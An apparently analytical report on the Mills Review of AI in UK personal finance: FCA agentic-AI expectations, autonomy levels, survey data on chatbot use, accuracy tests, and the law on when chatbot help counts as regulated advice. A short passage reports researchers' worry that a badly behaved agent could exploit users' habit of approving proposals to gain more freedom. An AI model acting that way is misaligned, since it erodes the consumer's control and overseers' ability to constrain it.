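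The FCA has since taken up much of recommendation 5. On 19 October, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the planned framework would cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Mills had summarised his recommendation in almost the same words.

In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that some agent products may need authorisation at launch and others may need it later, as they develop. The FCA's main concern was agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. A week later, it published examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need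 clear limits to protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026). Firms now know more about what the FCA expects, but the examples don't provide a shared format for mandates that every bank and insurer can read.

### Testing the levels

One product can sit at several levels at once. Anna's app might pay her gas bill without asking (level 5), seek approval before changing her insurer (level 4) and only explain her pension (level 1). Calling the whole app "level 5" would be misleading, because a level describes one kind of action under one set of permissions. The level also depends on whose role is in question. Anna may only observe a switch of insurer, while an underwriter at the insurer acts as an operator, using AI to check her application. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent. An agent's action could then be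 approved without any human approving it, and Mills's five human roles have no obvious place for this.

Approval doesn't guarantee control either. Feng and colleagues worry that bored users will approve whatever an agent proposes without checking it, and that a badly behaved agent could exploit this to gain more freedom. They point out that an agent that needs one simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none. Mills accepts that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to check, lack the right information or trust the output too readily. For Anna to have real control, a screen would have to show her that the new policy had no flood cover, and her old policy would have to keep running while she decided.

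Without those, her click may protect her less than a £450 limit that her bank enforces. An observer with firm limits could be safer than an approver with only a "confirm" button. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at each higher one. The level is a sensible starting point, but a regulator that looked only at the level would rate the observer's arrangement as riskier than the approver's, even if it were safer.

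Feng and colleagues developed the levels as a way of sorting cases, using argument and worked examples. They also propose a test in which an agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then gets more and more help until it passes. The least help it needs determines its level. But they present the test as an early idea and report no results. It would mostly measure the agent's capability, which they had set out to keep separate from autonomy.

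Other scales would sort the same agents differently. One in *Defining AI Agents* runs from systems that can do a single automated task to systems that can do every task without oversight. An agent that only switches home insurance, but does so without asking, would be near the bottom of that scale and at the top of Mills's. His consumer survey used three levels, so its answers about willingness to delegate do not correspond neatly to his five.

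This is a practical problem for recommendation 3, in which Mills asks the FCA to track how far firms and consumers move along the spectrum. A count of products at each level would be of little use. The FCA would learn more from records of what agents may do without asking, how often they exceed their mandates and how often customers reject their proposals. Even these records would need careful interpretation, because customers who approve 99% of proposals may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading them.

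## How people use chatbots for money decisions and what protection they expect

Several million people in the UK already ask AI about their finances, though few let it act for them. Mills's evidence for this comes mainly from the Yonder survey and the FCA's eight focus groups. The headline figures are easy to confuse because they measure four things: whether people use AI for finance, trust it, would let it act for them, and know what protection they have. The figures in the table come from the full survey results, the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*.

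| | Everyone surveyed (5,026) | Have used AI (3,473) | Use AI for finance (900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for at least one personal finance task | 16% | 23% | – |
| Think tools like ChatGPT give reliable financial information or advice | 26% | – | 57% |
| Would probably or definitely use AI that acts alone within set limits | 20% | 28% | – |
| Know they would have no formal route to redress | 40% | 43% | 39% |

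### Who uses AI for finance

The 16% covers tasks such as budgeting, managing debts and reviewing a pension. Mills equates it with about 9 million people, which treats it as a share of all adults. Elsewhere he gives it as a share of the 92% who do at least one such task, which would make it nearer 8 million. Yonder also asked about shopping for financial products. Of those who had shopped for or used one in the past year, 17% had used AI to help. Altogether, 900 people, or 18% of the sample, had used AI for either purpose.

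Some of them may not have used a general-purpose chatbot. Yonder asked about "an AI-enabled tool", which could also mean an assistant inside a bank's app. Mills still uses the 16% to show how many people ask general-purpose apps financial questions. In the same sentence he says that 28% of existing AI users do so, but Yonder's figure is 23%. He may have confused it with the share of AI users who would let AI act within set limits, which is 28%.

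Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance* reports a Lloyds Bank estimate that over 28 million adults turned to chatbots for financial guidance in a year. That is about three times Mills's number, probably in part because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who asked ChatGPT to explain compound interest once in the past year has used it for guidance, but might not say that they currently use AI to manage their savings. The consumer group Which? got a result much closer to Mills's. Its *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports that 17% of 4,189 adults surveyed in September 2025 said they relied on AI for financial advice. Yonder ran both the Which? survey and Mills's, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than a match between different pollsters would be.

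Among people who use AI for personal finance tasks, 72% ask it to summarise or explain things, and 61% ask it to suggest what they should do, based on information they provide. Suggesting what someone should do is much closer to a financial adviser's work than summarising or explaining, however the law classifies it. In the same group, 24% upload personal data or documents such as bank statements, and 14% give AI ongoing access to their data, accounts or software.

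Most people say they check the answers. Yonder asked people who had used AI to shop for products what they did next. Across six types of product, 62% to 80% said they had compared the AI's answer with other sources, while 14% to 25% said they had followed its suggestion. People may overstate how careful they are, but this is some evidence that users don't simply do what the AI suggests.

### The 45% who used AI for debt advice

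The Review found that 45% of people seeking debt advice had used AI to help, compared with 8% for home or vehicle insurance. Mills concludes that people turn to AI when decisions are complicated or stressful. This is plausible, but the debt figure is weak evidence for it.

Only 2% of the 5,026 respondents, or about 100 people, had sought debt advice in the past year, so the 45% represents about 45 people. Even if those 100 were a random sample of everyone seeking debt advice, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the true share could easily be 35% or 55%. The 2% is also rounded, so the group could have been as small as 76.

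A low rate of AI use can still mean many users if the product is common. About 1,860 people, or 37% of the sample, had shopped for or used vehicle insurance. Only 8% of them used AI for it, but that is roughly 150 people, more than three times the number who used AI for debt advice.

The denominator may also be a problem, because a person who asked ChatGPT about their credit card debts might tick "debt advice" for that reason, which would push the percentage up. When Yonder asked about managing debt, a more ordinary activity, 17% of those doing it used AI. The evidence supports saying that AI is already a common source of help for people in debt, but not that nearly half of them use it.

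### Trust, and what people think protects them

Mills writes in his executive summary that around 26% of people trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. The survey question was broader and covered whether such tools provide reliable "financial information or advice". Someone could answer yes because ChatGPT explains mortgages well, without wanting its opinion on which one to take. More people (36%) thought the tools were unreliable.

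AI users draw a similar distinction. Three-quarters trust AI to explain things clearly, but only 23% trust it to avoid giving misleading information. This is a sensible view. About a fifth of consumers use AI regularly and do trust it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them, and they are the people to worry about. Around half of them said they would probably or definitely use autonomous AI for their finances, compared with 21% of the more sceptical regular users.

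To test what people knew about protection, Yonder described someone using a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini to get advice about investment options, and asked what that person could do if something went wrong. Respondents could choose a right to complain to the firm, a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, neither, or "don't know". Forty per cent correctly chose neither, 21% chose at least one protection that does not apply, and 39% did not know.

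Of the 60% who failed to give the right answer, most were unsure rather than mistaken. People who already use AI for finance were no more likely than others to be right (39%), but they were more often mistaken, with 41% believing in a protection that did not exist. Experience seems to have made them wrongly confident instead of unsure. Some may have been thinking of a bank's own AI tool, where they would have a right to complain, but the question named ChatGPT and Gemini.

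Many people in the focus groups also assumed that safeguards were already in place, though they had a limited understanding of what is regulated. Others were less sure, and one asked, "am I protected or is it, kind of, you signed this secret waiver?" Eight groups in two cities are too few to show how common either view is, and the FCA used them partly to design the survey.

### Would people let AI act?

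The 20% who would let AI act within set limits were responding to hypothetical services that Yonder devised. Each respondent saw one of five services: moving money between accounts, switching products, managing insurance, borrowing, or saving and investing. Willingness was 36% when the AI only made recommendations, 30% when it acted with permission each time, and 20% when it acted alone under instructions given in advance. Respondents saw the three versions in that order.

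The second and third versions roughly match Mills's approver and observer levels. The first is harder to place, because an AI that monitors someone's accounts and makes suggestions unprompted does more than a tool they use only when they need it. The test had no version that matched his operator or collaborator levels, so it cannot show how people feel about moving along the whole spectrum.

The FCA translated the 20% into 11 million adults who "are likely to use" such AI. Only 4% said they would definitely use it, while 16% said "probably" and 68% said they probably or definitely would not. Respondents were not given a price, a named company or a sign-up form. People often fail to switch to a savings account they know is better, so "probably" is a poor guide to whether they will use a hypothetical service. The 20% could also be too low, since people tend to warm to technology once their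 friends use it.

The same survey gives reason to doubt the 20%. Only 13% of respondents would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, which an agent managing their money would usually need. Some people apparently liked the service but not the access it would require. Mills's main text wrongly applies the 13% to people who already use AI in financial services, for whom the figure is 36%.

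Immediately after giving the one-in-five figure, he also says demand is strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments. Current use of AI is highest, as a percentage, in those areas, but the ranking was different for the imagined services. Insurance came first at every level, with 46% wanting recommendations and 24% willing to let AI act alone. The figures for saving and investing were 34% and 20%, and Yonder did not test a separate pensions service. People may be asking AI about the tasks they find hardest but wanting it to take over the most tedious ones.

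Financially vulnerable people were more willing than average to let AI act alone, at 28%. They could gain a lot from an agent that prevented missed payments, but they would find it hardest to recover if it made a mistake.

### The advice gap

How good a chatbot needs to be depends partly on what people would do without it. According to Mills, only 9% of adults use traditional financial advice in a year. The "advice gap", meaning the people who could benefit from advice but do not get it, is smaller than the other 91%, because many people have no decision that would justify paying an adviser. In *Will the Mills AI Review get the advice gap*, Stacey Body, who runs the advice firm Aventur, puts the gap at 8.6 million adults. She has a commercial interest in advice, but she acknowledges that advisers have moved towards wealthier clients and that advice is not economic for most people.

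Savers hold around £300 billion in low-interest accounts. Among adults with at least £10,000 they could invest, 61% keep three-quarters or more of it in cash. Some have good reasons, such as buying a house next year, but many would probably be better off with even basic guidance.

### How good is the help?

Which? has tested chatbots twice. In September 2025 it put 40 questions to six tools and had its experts mark the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. The questions covered four subjects (money, law, health, and consumer rights and travel), so the scores don't measure financial help alone.

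Which?'s *Can you trust AI* reports that researchers put a deliberate error in one of their money questions. They asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, when the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

In 2026 Which? tested the free versions of five tools on 15 questions, this time all about personal finance:

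| Tool | Accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 68% |
| Copilot | 66% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 61% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 58% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 60% |

The percentages are average marks, so 58% for accuracy does not mean that 42% of answers were wrong. The tools did well on settled topics, such as how equity release works, but badly when an answer depended on current or local facts. ChatGPT invented a savings product and referred people with lost pensions to a service that no longer exists. Copilot and Google AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. When a question about travel insurance did not mention the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini described an American rule.

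Google reasonably objected that 15 questions were too few. Perplexity came top in 2025 and joint bottom in 2026, probably more because of the choice of questions than because its quality fell sharply. OpenAI said it got different results in its own tests with web search switched on.

A larger test by Saturn, a financial technology firm, produced worse results. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) reports that Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models and judged 57% of the answers incorrect or incomplete, rising to 88% for complex questions. Coverage of the test often omits the word "incomplete". For example, Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) describes the answers simply as wrong. An answer that leaves out a minor exception is much less dangerous than one that gets the main rule wrong, and Saturn's business may gain from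 doubts about free chatbots. Still, some of the errors were serious. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge, and a Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score.

The Open Data Institute used far more questions, over 22,000, and checked the answers against the government's website. Its results also raised doubts about accuracy. But it generated the questions artificially, and only some concerned money because they covered public services, such as how to apply for Universal Credit.

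Academic studies of broader financial planning are more encouraging. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on saving and investing. The researchers gave the requests to GPT-5.2, turned its advice into numbers, and simulated what would happen to people who followed it year after year. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and nearly all invested in diversified funds. That is better than what many of the respondents were doing.

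GPT-5.2 recommended that people who had lost their jobs cut their spending sharply, even when they had enough savings to avoid it. It also recommended a higher share of equities for "a man" than for a woman making the same request. More detailed requests improved some of the advice, but that is little help to people who don't know which details matter.

These results are compatible with Saturn's, because Choukhmane and colleagues tested the overall direction of the advice, while Saturn and Which? mostly tested whether particular answers were correct. A model can be right that someone should save more into a pension but wrong about how much the tax rules allow. The simulation also used American data and left out insurance, housing and debt management, where a single wrong fact can be expensive.

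Human advisers are an imperfect standard too. *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, 2026) describes a study that compared nine models with 190 professional advisers. Each recommended one of seven portfolios to ten fictional wealthy clients. Most models were too cautious. The most cautious set-up turned £100,000 into about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. But a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year cut the human result to £190,300, removing nearly all of the difference. Even the cautious portfolio might be an improvement for someone who would otherwise leave the money in cash.

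These results date quickly. GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model when Which? ran its first test, and OpenAI was promoting GPT-5.5 by the time it replied to the second. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6, and Google has replaced the Gemini 3 generation with Gemini 4. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, but Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results from the later GPT-5.6 Terra, so a new model does not always change the advice much. Mills also found that only 11% of AI users pay for access, and free versions may not include a company's best model.

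### Evidence of loss and benefit

It is harder to establish how often wrong answers cost people money. In a survey by the comparison site Uswitch, 23% of AI users said that incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem, and a quarter of those reported a financial loss, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). That would be about 6% of AI users, or a little over a million people if Uswitch is right that 5 million were harmed. Uswitch relied on self-reports, and it competes with chatbots for people looking for a better deal.

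An American survey by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, found that an even higher share, 19% of 2,000 adults, had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026). It seems unlikely that nearly a fifth of American adults had lost money this way by 2025. These surveys also don't show how much people would have lost by following a friend's tip or their own hunch.

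Debt advisers' reports are less systematic, but advisers can recognise bad advice. Citizens Advice, a charity that provides regulated debt advice, told the Mills Review that clients had acted on bad advice from AI and suffered as a result. Some had refused to believe their adviser when a chatbot disagreed, and advisers had seen AI cite fictional cases as real. Mills heard similar accounts from others in the sector. He links them to the "continued influence effect", in which false information keeps influencing people's decisions even after someone has corrected it. Advisers may therefore have to counter a chatbot's advice before giving their own.

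Neither Mills nor Citizens Advice says how many such cases there were or what they cost. Advisers are also more likely to meet people whose problems have got worse than people whose problems a chatbot solved. But some victims may never realise that they had bad advice. Which? (2026) told the Review about research in which members of the public preferred AI's legal advice to lawyers' because it was shorter and simpler. Its brevity and simplicity would also have made its errors hard for them to spot.

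The documented benefits often involve a chatbot referring someone to a human. The US television station WTVR reported on a woman who asked AI to compare her options for dealing with debt and found a non-profit credit counselling service, which helped lower the interest on her credit cards and drew up a repayment plan. The service said the number of people finding it through ChatGPT rose by 470% in one month, but it did not give the starting number.

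Money Advice Trust, a UK debt charity, says in *Our services help more than 216,000 people tackle £2.9bn of debt* that it became the most-cited source of debt advice on AI tools in 2025. That could help people who would never have called a debt charity. In Yonder's survey, 31% of AI users said a benefit of AI was not having to discuss financial difficulties with another person. But being cited often does not show that the chatbots passed on the charity's guidance correctly, or that people who needed an adviser contacted one.

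## When financial help from a chatbot counts as a regulated activity

A charity normally needs FCA permission before it can advise people on their debts. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots answer the same people's questions without it. Whether they need permission too depends on section 19 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, known as the general prohibition. Under it, nobody may carry on a regulated activity in the UK by way of business unless they are authorised or exempt. Breaking it is a crime. The Regulated Activities Order 2001 lists the activities, and a lawyer would work through five questions:

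1. **Activity:** Is the company doing something on the list, such as advising on investments or arranging deals?
2. **Product:** Does the activity relate to a product that the Order covers?
3. **Business:** Is the company doing it by way of business?
4. **Place:** Is it doing it in the UK?
5. **Exclusion:** Does the Order make an exception for this case?

The FCA explains how it reads the law in its Perimeter Guidance Manual (PERG). The most useful chapter for chatbots is *PERG 8 Financial promotion and related activities*, most of which dates from between 2005 and 2018, when the typical case was a website or a decision tree. If a company follows PERG, the FCA will treat the company as having complied with the law, but PERG does not bind the courts, so a customer who sues can still argue that the FCA has misread the law.

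### Information, guidance and advice

Information consists of facts and figures, while advice contains some opinion and amounts to a recommendation. The FCA's objective test is whether an impartial observer would conclude that the customer could reasonably have understood the words as advice. "This is a very good buy, but it's your decision" can be advice, and so can a one-sided selection of facts. If an investor asks for a recommendation, the FCA thinks any response is likely to count as advice. This matters for chatbots because most people who use AI for their personal finances ask it what they should do.

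To be regulated, investment advice must also concern the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. "Invest in Japan rather than Europe" is generic advice, which anyone may give. Advice to buy a particular Japanese share meets this condition, and the generic advice that led up to it then becomes part of the regulated activity. A long, generic conversation about risk could therefore become regulated because of its last message. Advice not to buy a particular fund, or to keep paying into one, also counts.

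Guidance is the everyday name for help that stops short of regulated advice. It includes information, generic advice and some ways of narrowing a list. A website that lets people filter funds by price or region is normally giving information. If an unauthorised operator's website sorts other companies' funds by the operator's own opinion of how risky they are, the FCA thinks the operator is probably giving regulated advice, because the customer is relying on its judgement.

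### The wider definition for unauthorised companies

The Mills Review describes regulated advice as personal recommendations based on individual circumstances. This test is right for most authorised firms but too narrow for a chatbot company without authorisation.

Since 2018 the law has had two definitions of investment advice. A firm that already has permission for some other regulated activity gives regulated advice only when it makes a personal recommendation. A recommendation is personal if it is presented as suitable for the customer or based on the customer's circumstances, and is not issued exclusively to the public. The original definition still applies to everyone else, and covers any advice on the merits of a particular investment, whether or not it is personal.

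The law on financial advice is in one respect stricter with unauthorised companies than with authorised ones. If a bank and an unauthorised chatbot each tell a user that a named fund is excellent value, knowing nothing about the user, the bank has not given regulated advice, but the chatbot's operator may have. The FCA's other rules still apply to the bank.

Regulated firms complained to Mills that they could not offer the personal support that unregulated AI platforms provide. The definition of advice does not favour the platforms, but regulated firms can still be at a disadvantage because the FCA does not treat general-purpose chatbots as giving regulated advice.

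Authorised firms also have a newer option, targeted support, which came fully into force on 6 April 2026, according to CMS's *HM Treasury* (2026). It lets a firm with the right permission suggest a pension or investment decision to a group of customers with something in common. For example, a firm might suggest a particular fund to customers who hold a lot of cash, have no expensive debts and will not need the money for at least five years. Targeted support is a regulated activity in its own right. A firm that provides it is not "advising on investments", as Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) (Providing Targeted Support)* (2026) explains. Penningtons' *Rethinking investor engagement* warns that firms unwilling to try it may be left offering only full advice or execution-only services, in which customers choose for themselves.

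A chatbot company needs authorisation to provide targeted support. The permission also doesn't suit what chatbots do well, because the firm must design its suggestion for a group, while a chatbot can base an answer on one person's salary, debts and plans. In March 2026 the FCA was still considering how to update its perimeter guidance (PERG) to reflect targeted support as a new activity.

### Savings, mortgages, debt and insurance

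The definition of investment advice does not cover ordinary savings accounts or National Savings products. A bank needs authorisation to take deposits, but recommending its account is not normally a regulated activity. Structured deposits, whose return depends on something like a share index, are an exception. Deposit aggregators, which place people's money with several banks, are not carrying on a regulated activity merely by doing that, although how they do it may involve one. The FCA has suggested that the government may need to bring them under regulation if concerns about harm grow.

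Advising on regulated mortgage contracts is a separate regulated activity. Personal pensions fall under the definition of an investment, but most rights in an employer's occupational scheme do not. Insurance, including ordinary home contents cover, also meets the definition because the Order treats the policyholder as an investor.

Debt counselling means advising a borrower about how to pay off or otherwise deal with a debt under a credit agreement, and it does not require the adviser to recommend a product. A chatbot that tells someone to stop paying a particular credit card and seek a formal arrangement with their creditors could be doing it without naming a company. Keeping advice generic, which leaves many investment conversations outside the perimeter, therefore gives much less protection when the subject is debt. Mills notes that the boundary problem extends to debt, savings, pensions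 and mortgages, though much of the public argument has been about investments.

### Arranging and promoting

A company can need authorisation without giving any advice, because arranging deals can also be a regulated activity. Arranging covers steps that bring about a particular deal, meaning the deal would not have happened without them. It also covers arrangements made with a view to other people dealing, which is potentially much broader.

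A website that carries a broker's advertisement is not usually arranging, because the rules exclude merely enabling the parties to communicate. The FCA takes a different view if the website puts its own brand on the broker's service, endorses it or negotiates special rates for readers. Commission based on the amount of business is another warning sign, though not a decisive one. A chatbot that gives a plain link to a broker is therefore much less likely to count as arranging than one that encourages the user to sign up and earns its operator commission. Mills expects referral fees and paid placement to become more common in AI products.

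Section 21 of the Act separately bars an unauthorised business from communicating an "invitation or inducement" to engage in investment activity, unless a suitably authorised firm has approved the communication or an exemption applies. To count as a promotion, the communication has to be persuasive. "Shares are the way to make your fortune, and we can help you buy them" may be a promotion even though it recommends no particular share. A dry comparison of funds that ends by recommending one may be advice without being a promotion.

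The restriction on financial promotions also covers some products that the advice rules do not cover. For example, persuading someone to open a savings account can be a promotion, although there are exemptions for deposits.

This test fits chatbots badly because it depends on whether a reasonable observer would think the communicator intended to persuade. A minister told Parliament in 2000 that an inducement involves some "design or purpose" on the communicator's part. That purpose is easy to identify if an operator has told its model to favour a paying partner, but it is harder to say whose purpose is behind an enthusiastic sentence that no person wrote or approved.

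### Business, territory and exclusions

A free service can still count as a business, because the FCA accepts that advertising or sponsorship can give it a commercial purpose. A chatbot with millions of users and paid subscriptions seems to meet the business test easily. But for investment advice, the company must be carrying on the business of *advising*, and it could argue that its business is running a general assistant. Mills wants the perimeter review to examine this.

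A company based in California may still need UK authorisation, since it can carry on a regulated activity in the UK over the internet. The Order excludes some advice from overseas companies that do not provide it from a permanent place of business in the UK, typically when the customer approached them first. A user who opens ChatGPT and asks about funds has arguably made the first approach. The result may depend on where the company runs the service and how it has marketed it in the UK.

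Another exclusion covers newspapers, broadcasts and regularly updated news or information services, provided that their principal purpose is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to buy or sell investments. A general-purpose chatbot easily meets this condition, but it is much less clear that a private answer written for one person resembles any of these publications or services.

### Five cases

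The likely answers below assume that the chatbot's operator has no FCA authorisation. FSCS stands for the Financial Services Compensation Scheme.

| Case | Likely answer | Redress |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot explains what an ISA is | Unregulated information | None |
| A chatbot names a fund for a user who gave their age, income and goals | Probably advice under PERG, though the FCA's published view points the other way | None |
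| A chatbot ranks savings accounts | Not regulated advice | None for a bad ranking, though the FSCS still protects eligible deposits if the bank fails |
| An insurer's app answers inside ChatGPT | The insurer is responsible for its own app's answers | Complaint to the insurer, then the Ombudsman |
| An agent moves money between accounts | Possibly a payment service | Complaint to the bank, and to the agent's operator if it is authorised |

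An explanation of how an ISA, a type of tax-free account, works is information. Davies uses the same example in *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary*, and warns that AI can move very quickly from explaining to recommending an action and carrying it out. Even "a stocks and shares ISA would suit you better than a cash one" is usually generic advice, because an ISA is a wrapper and the user still has to choose what goes in it. It is less clear what counts as generic when the user asks which provider's ISA to open. In one of its worked examples, the FCA treats advice about which ISA product to invest in as a personal recommendation, even though the adviser has ignored the rest of the customer's finances.

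If a user tells the chatbot that she is 34, earns £42,000 and wants to retire at 60, and it names a global index fund, the exchange closely resembles another of the FCA's examples. In that example, a website takes account of a customer's age, resources, family plans and retirement plans before displaying products. The FCA thinks this is likely to be a personal recommendation, and regulated advice if the firm is unauthorised. The chatbot's answer therefore seems to meet even the narrower definition. Its operator would do better to argue about the business test or the exclusions for information services and overseas companies.

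Ranking savings accounts normally falls outside the advice rules because of the product test. If the ranking included a structured deposit or an investment fund, the advice rules would apply to that item. The promotion rules could also apply if a bank had paid for first place and the chatbot urged people to open the account. FSCS protection covers the deposit, up to £120,000 per person at each authorised bank, but not interest that someone missed out on because the chatbot used last month's rates.

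*FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* (Hughes, 2026) reported in September that the FCA was considering whether its regulatory perimeter needed to expand. But an authorised insurer stays inside the perimeter when it puts its app in someone else's chatbot, and its customers can complain about what the app told them.

The difficulty arises when the chatbot adds its own comments to an app's output. If the insurer's app returns three quotes and ChatGPT adds that the second looks best, the host may have advised on a particular insurance contract. It may also be arranging a contract, especially if it earns commission, and some of the exclusions for people who introduce customers do not apply to insurance. A customer reading a single conversation might not know which company said what, and would need to keep a record of it to make a complaint.

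An AI agent that moves cash between a person's own accounts may fall largely outside the Regulated Activities Order, because no investment is involved. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 separately cover online services that start a payment from an account held with another provider, and a company offering such a service normally needs FCA authorisation. It is unclear whether the agent's operator is providing that service or the customer is using software to operate their own account, especially when the agent uses the bank's website as the customer would.

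A bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, but it may argue that a customer who gave an agent access authorised the payments the agent then made. The customer can take that dispute to the Ombudsman. If the agent buys a fund, it is probably bringing about a deal, which is the regulated activity of arranging. If it chooses the investments at its own discretion, its operator may also be managing them, which is regulated too.

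### Who the adviser would be

An AI system cannot legally be the adviser. The Mills Review cites the Law Commission's position that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. The responsible party has to be a company or a person, and there are four candidates.

The app's operator is usually the strongest candidate for the person giving the advice. When software produces signals to buy, sell or hold particular investments, the FCA generally regards the advice as coming from "the person responsible for the provision of the software". For ChatGPT, that would be OpenAI, which also develops the model.

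A developer that only supplies a model to someone else's app is further from the FCA's perimeter. The closest comparison in PERG is with engineers who build a website for a fee and have no other interest in it. The FCA does not regard them as communicating the promotions on the site. But a company that supplies authorised firms still has to check its own regulatory position. In January 2025 the DRCF, a forum of UK digital regulators that includes the FCA, gave informal advice to a business whose AI took notes and drafted suitability letters for financial advisers. The advice covered the FCA's perimeter guidance, how to get authorised, and data protection.

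If a bank builds a model into its own service, the natural adviser is the bank.

The user can be responsible too. PERG makes an exception when the user has enough control over the settings and inputs that the signals are really the user's own. This might cover someone who writes detailed trading rules and asks a model to apply them, but it probably wouldn't cover someone who types "which fund should I buy?", because in that case the model supplies nearly all the judgement.

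### The FCA's view and the case against it

In its March 2026 perimeter report, the FCA told consumers that people using general-purpose models "aren't receiving regulated advice" and do not have Ombudsman or FSCS protection. It thought a model deployed specifically to provide financial advice was likely to be inside the perimeter. The main reason it gave for the distinction was that general-purpose tools "aren't set up" to help with financial advice or decisions.

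The solicitor Gareth Fatchett writes in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". His team tested it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. He accepts that there are "genuine legal complications".

Part of the disagreement may come from the two meanings of "regulated advice". If it means advice from a regulated firm, with the protections that go with it, the FCA's statement is plainly right and a useful warning. If it means advice that a company needs authorisation to give, the statement is much more doubtful, because PERG focuses on what the adviser said and how the customer could reasonably have understood it. A tool's general purpose matters to the exclusion for information services, and perhaps to the business test, but it does not turn a recommendation into information.

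The FCA's contrast with specialist tools suggests that it meant to make a legal point. But it has not publicly applied each test to an answer like the one in the fund example, and Mills evidently thought the question was still open. He asked for a review with legal expertise to examine how PERG applies to conversations, what result the business test gives, and how the promotion and arranging rules work when one conversation includes all of these activities. The Treasury minister and the FCA's chief executive had already agreed in April to work together on how AI affects the perimeter, according to HM Treasury (2026).

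On the present wording, Fatchett has the stronger argument about whether a chatbot can give advice. It is less clear whether the chatbot's operator is breaking the law, because the operator might not meet the business test or might fall within an exclusion. A court would have to decide, and until one does, the FCA's published position makes a prosecution unlikely.

### What follows from acting without authorisation

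Breaching the general prohibition carries up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine. An unlawful financial promotion carries the same maximum penalties, though a person has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions and used all due diligence. The customer may also be able to get out of an agreement.

Making agreements unenforceable is a poor remedy for illegal advice from a chatbot. The company's own agreement with the customer may be unenforceable, but that may only be a £20 subscription, while the customer lost money in a fund bought from somebody else. Section 27 of the Act can also make an agreement with an authorised firm unenforceable if it resulted from a third party's unlawful regulated activity. The Court of Appeal applied this in *Adams v Options* (2021), in which an unauthorised introducer had steered a man into a pension with an authorised provider.

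An investment platform could in theory face the same claim from someone who had acted on what a chatbot said. But a court can enforce the agreement if that is just and equitable. It has to consider whether the platform knew what the third party was doing, so a platform that did not know about the conversation would have a strong case for enforcement.

A finding that a chatbot had given regulated advice would not give customers access to the usual routes to redress. The Ombudsman and the FSCS mainly cover authorised firms, so a customer of a company that should have been authorised but wasn't would generally still have to go to court. Making an activity regulated protects customers only once the company obtains authorisation or stops the activity.

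### Disclaimers and terms of use

The FCA has so far concentrated on making the boundary clearer. Jessica Rusu said in a speech on 19 October that its answer was "not simply to expand our remit", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reported that she asked providers of general-purpose AI for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers. In a July survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking about it, the FCA found that 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated.

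A disclaimer can help a customer understand a service, but it may not change the service's legal classification. Under the FCA's guidance in PERG, a disclaimer is unlikely to work if the firm says an investment would suit the customer, or if the customer can reasonably expect the recommendation to reflect their circumstances. "This is not financial advice" would probably fail on both counts if it followed an answer that began "given your age and income, I'd choose this fund". The FCA favours a prominent explanation of the service's limits and answers that stay within them.

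The same applies to terms of use, which fewer people read. In its 2025 terms, OpenAI told users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and Google told users not to rely on Gemini's answers as financial advice. Such terms may help a company argue that it never offered to act as an adviser. But they are weak evidence of what a user understood if the chatbot asked about her income and retirement date before recommending a fund.

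## The case for considering direct regulation of general-purpose models

Better disclaimers would still leave the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini outside the FCA's supervision. The bolder idea, featured in headlines about the Mills Review, is to regulate AI models directly, which could mean at least four things.

| Form of regulation | What it would control | Support in the Mills Review |
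|---|---|---|
| Licensing the developer | Which companies may build or supply models | None |
| Regulating the consumer app | How an app such as ChatGPT handles money questions from people in the UK | Partial: Mills wants the FCA to study the apps but proposes no rules for them |
| Regulating one activity | A defined act, such as recommending a named fund in a chat, whoever does it | Strongest: he wants tools ready for this in case risks emerge |
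| Setting requirements for the model | How the model itself behaves, for instance how accurately it answers tax questions | Very little: he wants the FCA to be able to assess models but not to certify them |

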